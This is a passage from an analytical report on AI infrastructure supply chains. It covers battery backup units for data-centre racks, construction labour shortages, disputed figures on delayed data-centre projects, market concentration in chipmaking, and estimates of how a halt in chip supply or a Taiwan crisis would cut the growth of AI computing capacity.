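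Older data centres keep the lead-acid or lithium-ion batteries of their central uninterruptible power supply in a separate room. These batteries carry the load for 10 to 30 seconds, according to *Batteries for AI Data Centres* (Hawkins, 2026). A battery backup unit (BBU) sits in the server rack instead. In one common design, a 48-volt battery shelf feeds the same power line as the rack's normal supply. The shelf can respond to a power dip where it occurs, discharge during peaks in demand and recharge afterwards.

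A BBU needs cells that deliver a lot of power for a short time. Carrying a 1 MW rack for 30 seconds takes only 8.3 kWh, about 15% of what the average electric car battery held in 2021, but the battery has to release it hundreds of times faster than a car normally would. In the presentation *Energy Storage Systems for Data Centers (DCs)*, Tadanobu (2026), the head of Panasonic's battery company, expects the power needed per rack to rise from 30 kW in 2024 to 1 MW in 2028. Panasonic plans to raise the output of each cell from 80 watts to over 200. Even then, the number of cells needed to carry a whole rack, not counting spares, would grow from 375 to up to 5,000.

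Panasonic is adding supercapacitors to handle the fastest swings. They store less energy than batteries but charge and discharge faster. The company plans to start mass-producing these units by March 2027.

### Has Panasonic sold out?

In March 2026, Network World's *Panasonic says datacenter batteries are selling out and AI is to blame* (2026) reported that large cloud companies had committed to buy more than 80% of Panasonic's planned output through fiscal 2029. Panasonic's own *Empowering AI Stability at Scale* (2026) makes the weaker claim that agreements on projects, some still in development, cover that share of planned sales, apparently the target of 800 billion yen for the year to March 2029. A customer that helps design a battery will probably buy it, but has not necessarily placed a firm order for a fixed quantity.

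In June, Tadanobu raised the target to about 1 trillion yen and said that Panasonic had already secured "awards", which it defines as agreements on development and orders, for the products in the forecast. Smaller customers may therefore gain little from the higher target.

Panasonic is expanding quickly by reusing factories built for car batteries. It began shipping data-centre cells from a converted line in Osaka in April 2026 and aims to triple its Japanese capacity for such cells within three years. Its Kansas factory should start mass-producing them in the year to March 2029. Reuters' *Panasonic to start US data centre battery production by fiscal 2028* (2026) puts Panasonic's investment in the battery business at 350 billion yen, or about $2.2 billion. Taiwan's Dynapack is also expanding. Lee (2026), in *AI server BBU demand triples battery-module capacity ahead of 800V HVDC rollout*,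 reports that Dynapack's president expects battery backup units to become standard in AI servers that use a new 800-volt power system.

A general shortage of battery cells is unlikely to hold data centres back for long. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030. Even if every battery could run for four hours, far longer than a BBU does, data centres would need only 80–100 GWh of cells. In 2025 alone, the world's cell factories appeared to have more than 2,000 GWh of unused capacity, left over from the boom that followed the battery shortage.

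The greater risk is that data centres depend on a few suppliers of suitable cells and finished units. Panasonic claims 80% of the market for batteries distributed among server racks, based on its own analysis of an outside survey. If that is roughly right, a long stoppage at its Japanese plants would leave customers looking for replacements they have not tested.

China could also restrict supply. In October 2025, it announced that exporters would need licences for lithium-ion batteries storing at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, and for some cathode and graphite anode materials. A month later it suspended these rules until 10 November 2026. High-power cells usually store less than the limit, so the rules on materials would probably matter more to BBU makers than the rules on finished batteries. A one-year suspension gives little security to a company planning a factory to open in 2028.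 Digital Watch reports that China supplies over 40% of American battery imports, and Tadanobu plans to shift more than half of Panasonic's data-centre supply chain to North America by March 2029.

### Electricians and the people who test the building

A large American data centre employs 1,500 to 3,000 workers at the peak of construction, according to *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), from the consultancy BRG's ThinkSet. Over 60% of data-centre providers report trouble finding qualified candidates. Coordinators for electrical and mechanical work are among the hardest to hire, as are commissioning managers, who oversee the testing of power, cooling and backup systems before customers move in.

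The United States had an average of about 481,000 unemployed construction workers in 2025, but Introl puts the construction industry's shortage at 439,000 workers. Both figures can be right only if many of the unemployed live too far from the work or lack the skills for it. An American electrician usually spends four or five years as an apprentice, so someone who starts in 2026 will qualify after most of the sites now under construction have opened.

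The evidence that this shortage delays projects comes mostly from employers and consultants. ThinkSet reports delays but does not count the projects affected, and BRG sells advice on construction problems. At a data centre in New Jersey, slow installation delayed computing capacity, although Knuhtsen and colleagues do not blame a shortage of workers. In March 2025, the developer DataOne promised Nebius, which rents out AI computing, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. Late deliveries delayed the project by about two months. The walls and roof went up very fast, but the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer. In mid-December, satellite images showed workers still installing the second batch of chillers, and only about 25 MW had power. The first 50 MW were probably complete in January or February 2026, which is still fast by the industry's standards.

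A shortage of electricians would have the same effect. Suppose a 50 MW building needs 60,000 days of electrical work. With 400 electricians, the job takes 150 working days. With 300, it takes 200, which delays testing, server delivery and the first customers by ten weeks. At the IEA's prices, the finished site would cost about $2.25 billion, so financing it for ten idle weeks at 10% a year would cost about $43 million. If an electrician costs $500 a day, doubling pay for all 400 would add $30 million, so the owner would save money even if hiring the missing 100 away from other building sites meant doubling everyone's pay.

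When data centres outbid other projects for workers, the shortage shifts to those projects. ThinkSet notes that hospitals, waterworks, roads and factories need many of the same workers and face higher costs or longer waits when they are outbid.

Another response is to assemble more of the equipment in advance in factories, where a smaller team can do the work. This reduces the number of workers needed on site, as long as the factories can find enough staff.

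### Were half of America's new data centres cancelled?

Wang (2026) estimated in February, in *Data center outlook* for the data company Sightline Climate, that 30–50% of the data centre capacity announced worldwide for 2026 was unlikely to come online by the end of the year. Sightline counted at least 16 GW in about 140 projects, of which 5 GW were under construction and 11 GW were only announced, according to Utility Dive (2026). That spring, many news outlets reported that nearly half of the American data centres planned for 2026 would face delay or cancellation. The claim traces back to Sightline's estimate, but Wang's figure was global and she did not estimate how much developers would cancel.

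On 1 April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data for a report on the United States, where developers planned about 12 GW for 2026. According to Digital Watch's summary, close to half of the planned American projects would face delay or cancellation. TechSpot (2026) then applied the worldwide figures of 30–50% and 140 projects to the United States.

Even Sightline's original estimate implies that more capacity will open in 2026 than in 2025. If half of the 16 GW came late, 8 GW would still open, compared with nearly 6 GW in 2025, which was a record according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Delays were also common in 2025, when 26% of 110 projects due that year were late (Latitude Media, 2026).

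Knuhtsen and colleagues object mainly to what Sightline counted as planned. A data centre can take more than four years from buying the land to opening, yet in 2025 some new developers announced sites with opening dates in 2026. The developer of one, Data City in Texas, promised 300 MW in 2026 as the start of a 5 GW campus, but satellite images show no construction. Calling such a project delayed implies that it once had a realistic schedule. The researchers also say that Sightline missed many real projects, because the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves.

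SemiAnalysis sells a competing data set, and outsiders cannot check most of its work. Its forecast of the capacity that large cloud companies will build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% over six months. A stable forecast can still be wrong, but the firm also predicted some delays before the companies announced them.

Those delays had varied causes. At Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, they included permits, a redesign for new servers and bad weather. In New Mexico, Oracle and its developer planned to run a campus on gas turbines but switched to fuel cells after struggling to get air-quality permits. The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline, and the state refused to let it cross public land. SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029.

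Sightline and SemiAnalysis do not break down the late capacity by cause, so their figures do not show how much is due to equipment, permits, finance or unrealistic announcements. A quarter of Sightline's 140 projects had no announced power source, which suggests that many were at an early stage. Finance may cause more delays in future, since the IEA expects investment to absorb almost all the cash that the largest AI companies generate in 2026.

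A large share of announced projects will probably open late or never, but most of those that have land, permits and power and have ordered their equipment will probably open roughly on time. Cancelling a speculative project does little to help the others, because its developer usually had not ordered a transformer.

The IEA raised its forecast during the year of the supposed cancellations. Earlier in 2026, it expected data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030. By November, it expected roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Consumption was 485 TWh in 2025, so it would have to grow by about 103 TWh a year to reach that level, compared with about 70 TWh in 2025. Builders and equipment makers would therefore have to add capacity considerably faster than they did in 2025, which was a record year.

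## What a halt in chip supply would do to AI

Even a data centre with enough power and cooling is of little use without accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A few companies control key steps in making these chips. If one of these steps stopped, existing AI services could continue on the accelerators already in data centres, but the rapid growth that AI companies plan on would slow sharply or stop.

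### From design software to a finished accelerator

A company such as Nvidia uses specialised software to design an accelerator. A foundry, usually TSMC, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers using many chemicals and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which draw the finest patterns. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging plant mounts it beside the processor. Other companies then assemble the accelerators into servers.

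Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the concentration of these steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which American competition authorities use when they review mergers. The index is the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = (first firm's share in %)² + (second firm's share in %)² + …

Three companies make all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the largest has about 57% of the market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. If the other two HBM makers have 22% and 21%, the score is 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174, the figure Akimitsu reports. American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

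The table gives Akimitsu's figures as of July 2026. They do not cover chemicals or server assembly. A dash means only the leading share is available.

| Step | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |
| Other chip-factory equipment | 70% (five firms) | – |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (five firms) | – |
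| Production of the most advanced processors | 92% (Taiwan) | – |
| HBM | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |

The figure for Taiwan comes from a 2021 report. Bloomberg Economics estimates Taiwan's share at only 62%, based on factory capacity in 2024 (Insurance Journal, 2026). The two sources may also define advanced chips differently. The newer figure is probably the better estimate for advanced chips in general, but Taiwan's share of AI accelerators is likely higher because Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all rely on TSMC.

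### What the score leaves out

A high score means that customers have few alternatives today, but it does not measure how soon losing a supplier would affect them or how long they would need to replace it. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, scores 9,804, almost as high as EUV machines, because China produces about 99% of it. But gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining, and Western refineries recover almost none of theirs. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing aluminium and zinc processing could yield five times the gallium the world now produces. Refineries would need extra equipment to recover it, whereas a competitor to ASML would have to develop a machine that no other company makes.

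Scores by firm also don't show whether firms are in the same country. The organisations that develop leading AI models score about 490 by firm but over 5,000 by country, because almost all of them are in the United States or China. Two of the three HBM makers are South Korean, so one event there could stop both. Losing a supplier with a small market share can also stop production. Nexperia had about 5% of its market when the loss of its chips stopped a Honda plant.

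### Lost growth and lost service

Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles every d months and no new chips arrive for T months. Without the halt, capacity would have grown by a factor of 2^(T/d). If no machines fail, it instead stays where it was, so when the halt ends:

shortfall relative to trend = 1 − 2^(−T/d)

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. By another Epoch AI estimate, the total computing power of installed AI chips tripled in 2025, equivalent to doubling every 7.6 months. If sales keep growing at their present rate, growth in the installed total should slow towards doubling every nine months.

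| Length of halt | Shortfall if capacity doubles every 9 months | Shortfall if capacity triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 24% |
| 6 months | 37% | 42% |
| 12 months | 60% | 67% |
| 24 months | 84% | 89% |

These percentages compare capacity with what companies expected to have, and the loss of existing capacity would be much smaller. In January 2026, the installed total exceeded the equivalent of 15 million H100s, a common Nvidia accelerator, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If that total normally grew 2.5-fold in a year, a year's halt would prevent the addition of 22.5 million H100 equivalents. If 9% of the existing machines failed in the same year, the world would lose about 1.4 million.

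The shortfall may last long after deliveries resume. Suppose capacity starts at 100 and would normally reach 250 after one year and 625 after two. If chipmakers restart after a year at the output they had before the halt and then grow as usual, capacity reaches only 250 after two years, 60% below trend. If they kept expanding their factories during the halt and can produce everything planned for the second year, they add 375 and capacity reaches 475, 24% below trend.

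### How many machines fail in a year?

Most faults that interrupt AI training leave the hardware usable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job on about 32,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of accelerator. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, equivalent to about 840 a year. Some came from software bugs or maintenance, and 37 came from just seven servers. If each interruption had destroyed a server, little of the cluster would have been left after a year at that rate. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes fixed 73% of failures.

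Tom's Hardware calculated the 9% failure rate used above from an earlier Meta training run on 16,384 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted that run 220 times in 54 days. The calculation treats each fault as a lost GPU, so it probably overstates permanent losses.

Longer records suggest lower failure rates. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* examines data from the Titan supercomputer, where over 95% of the best-cooled GPUs survived for three years, a loss of less than 2% a year. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 128 second-hand GPUs for a year and had 58 incidents, 50 of which needed only a reset. They replaced five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. That is 6.25 replacements per 100 GPUs, but fewer than 1% of the GPUs themselves failed. They had tested the GPUs first and removed the weak ones, which helped keep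 failures low.

Newer chips may be less durable. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the previous generation, perhaps because they have more memory. Such errors often leave the GPU usable, so H100s do not necessarily wear out 3.2 times as fast.

### When spare parts run out

If operators cannot get repairs, even a low monthly failure rate can take many machines out of service within a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, where many failures required repair by the vendor. If 3% of working machines fail each month and repairs take half a month, about 1.5% of machines are out of service at any time. If a parts shortage lengthens repairs to three months, that share rises to about 8%. If repairs stop entirely, 31% of the machines are out of service after a year.

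Repairs can be slow even without a shortage. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators where repair time was limited mainly by the schedules of outside service firms. During a halt, operators could salvage seven spare GPUs from an eight-GPU server with one broken GPU, if the design allows them to be swapped. This would keep the loss closer to the failure rate of single GPUs than to that of whole servers.

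A parts shortage would probably disrupt training before it disrupted everyday use. A chatbot's requests can go to another server if one fails, but most large training runs need every GPU to work at once. Salpekar and colleagues expected a fault every 18 minutes in a training run on 100,000 GPUs. Restarting took 10 minutes, which left 44% of the time for training. Their method lets unaffected groups of GPUs continue after a fault, which raises that share to 80%. Operators also keep standby GPUs to speed up restarts, and a parts shortage would use these up.

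### Losing one supplier for a year

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much AI capacity the world would lose without its main lithography or packaging supplier. A rough calculation can again start with a capacity of 100 that normally grows to 250 in a year.

If ASML stopped delivering machines, foundries could still make chips on the machines they have. In the simplest case, chip output would stay at its present level instead of growing, and installed computing capacity would keep rising at its current rate. For example, a capacity of 100 that is on course to grow 2.5-fold in a year is initially growing at a rate of about 92 a year, so it would reach about 192 after a year instead of 250.

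If TSMC's advanced packaging stopped, only 10% of the world's advanced packaging capacity would remain. Accelerators can't be finished without it, so their makers could finish only a tenth as many, however much high-bandwidth memory they had. Computing capacity would grow by 15 instead of 150.

| What stops for 12 months | Capacity at the end | Shortfall relative to trend |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | – |
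| New lithography machines | 192 | 23% |
| TSMC's advanced packaging | 115 | 54% |
| All new AI chips | 100 | 60% |

ASML's market has the higher concentration score, but losing TSMC's packaging would do more than twice as much damage in the first year as losing the supply of new lithography machines from ASML. After two years without new machines, the shortfall would have grown from 23% to 55%.

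These figures leave out adaptation. Foundries could use existing machines to make accelerators instead of phone chips, and better designs could get more computing power from each wafer. Other packaging firms would also try to expand. But the lithography estimate assumes that ASML's spare parts and technicians remain available. Without them, chip output would fall as existing machines broke down.

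Buying accelerators from a second company protects against only some of these failures. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta added AMD accelerators to a fleet that had used only Nvidia's. At first the AMD machines interrupted training more often, but their failure rate has more than halved from its peak and is approaching the Nvidia machines' rate. Meta is therefore less exposed to problems at Nvidia, but Nvidia and AMD both depend on TSMC to make their chips.

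### A blockade or war over Taiwan

Bloomberg Economics' report in Insurance Journal covers scenarios including a blockade of Taiwan and a war between the United States and China. The table shows the estimated changes in the first year.

| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| American GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| Chinese GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| Taiwanese GDP | −12.5% | −40% (assumed) |
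| Advanced electronics output | −60% | −75% outside China |
| Output of other chip-using industries | −30% | −65% outside China |

Bloomberg Economics estimates that the war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. It assumes that trade between the United States and China stops completely, that China halts its own chip exports and that financial markets fall. It also assumes that each crisis lasts a year, although it considers a few months plausible for a war and expects a blockade to end much sooner. It gives both scenarios a low probability. The most likely of its five scenarios is a smaller rise in tension, which would cost 0.2% of world GDP.

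In both crises, the output of chip-using industries falls in proportion to the supply of chips. This fixed-proportions rule overstated the losses when researchers applied it to every input in the British economy, but it is more reasonable for electronics, where a missing chip often stops production. Industries that use chips directly account for only about $6 trillion of world output. Even a 75% fall in all of them would remove $4.5 trillion, so more than half of the $10.6 trillion loss must come from spillovers to other industries, lost trade and falling markets.

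Other estimates of the loss from a war are similar, but those for a blockade differ more. Vision of Humanity reports estimates of $10 trillion for a war and $2.7 trillion for a blockade, while Bloomberg Economics' 5.3% for a blockade equals about $5.9 trillion. A report that Finviz cites puts the loss of American output at 11%, compared with Bloomberg Economics' 6.6% for a war.

If a blockade removed 62% of new accelerators for a year, AI capacity would be 37% below trend. The shortfall would be closer to 54% if most of TSMC's packaging plants are in Taiwan, because there would be nowhere to package processors made elsewhere.

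Bloomberg Economics expects chip stocks to run out within weeks. Fortune (2023) quotes a warning that it would be "extraordinarily difficult" to keep the factories running without imported materials and maintenance services. If the factories survived a blockade, they could still need months to resume exports, especially if a lack of materials had left them idle. Recovery from physical damage would take much longer, since a new factory needs four or five years before enough of its chips work.

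*Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Maremonti, 2026) recommends that the European Union and Taiwan agree on early warnings and stockpiling. Stockpiling is practical for cheap control chips but much less so for accelerators, because a company that stores an accelerator may lose the chip's most profitable years.

### Who would lose access first?

Owners of accelerators would be safest. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Customers with long contracts for machines that already exist would probably keep access to them. A contract for future chips would be worth less, because the supplier could declare force majeure, as Qatar's gas company did.

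Customers who rent computing by the hour would face higher prices first. Much of the world's AI computing is outside the leading AI laboratories, which could try to outbid other users for it and would have strong reason to do so. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. After a one-year halt, a developer planning to repeat that growth would have 75% less computing power than it expected, unless it took over someone else's capacity.

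Cloud companies would also have to choose between using scarce processors for their own AI products and renting them to customers. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that a company with its own cloud can reserve processors for itself while competing with the businesses that rent from it. Universities and start-ups without reserved capacity would be in a weak position.

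Many businesses that use AI pay a model provider instead of owning or renting accelerators, and the provider may rent its machines from a cloud company. If the provider raises prices or restricts access, such a business can switch to another provider's model, but only if that provider has machines to spare. Suppose one provider handles 30% of all requests and stops. The others can take over all of its work if they normally run at 70% of capacity, but only about a quarter of it if they run at 90%. A long chip halt would push every provider towards full use, so an ordinary technical failure would do more harm than it does now.

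The low concentration score for AI models is therefore only partly reassuring. It also comes from a single service, OpenRouter, which lets customers switch easily between models, so its users probably depend less on one provider than most businesses do.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, have begun to document who depends on whom. Their program started from 36 model providers and searched news articles, press releases and company blogs, and a language model extracted the relationships described in them. The resulting map includes about 9,700 organisations but omits private deals. Public announcements also rarely reveal how much spare capacity a customer could get from a second provider.

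### The case for resilience and the case for fragility

The best evidence for resilience is that old accelerators remain useful. Google has said that some of its own AI chips have run at full use for eight years, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip, as Goedecke notes. Both companies benefit if people believe their hardware lasts, but the Titan data support their claims.

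Owners often replace accelerators that still work. An analysis in Fortune (2026) found that an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year but lost over $4,400 in its fourth. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that when a data centre has limited power, newer chips can earn several times as much from the same electricity. During a halt, no newer chips would arrive, and rising rental prices could make the old ones profitable again.

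AI companies could also move computing power from research and training to serving customers. If a developer used 60% of its machines for research and training (an assumed share) and moved half of those, the share serving customers would rise from 40% to 70%, a 75% increase in capacity. Better software would help too. The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen at least ninefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Better chips explain some of the decline, but software and models could continue to improve without them.

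Putting retired chips back into use would add little computing capacity. When Cao and colleagues ran a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) on 128 old GPUs, they got about 4% as much text per second as from eight current Nvidia accelerators. The old GPUs did much better with a small model, but used far more electricity per word than new chips.

The case for fragility depends largely on growing demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If demand grew 2.5-fold during a one-year halt while 9% of machines failed, providers could meet only 36% of it without gains in efficiency. Existing users might keep their service, but many new customers would have to wait, and a hospital or business that had planned on more capacity could not count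 on buying it. AI companies would also have borrowed and built for growth that did not happen.

A physical accident at one data centre would threaten AI less than a halt in chip supply, because computing capacity is spread across sites more widely than chip production is. The 86 sites covered by Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, an average of roughly 0.5% each.

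The evidence suggests that existing AI services would withstand a halt of several months, but their growth would be vulnerable. The effects of a halt of several years are harder to judge because they would depend on repairs. At a failure rate of 9% a year, half of today's machines would still work after seven years, whereas at 3% a month with no repairs, half would be lost in less than two years.
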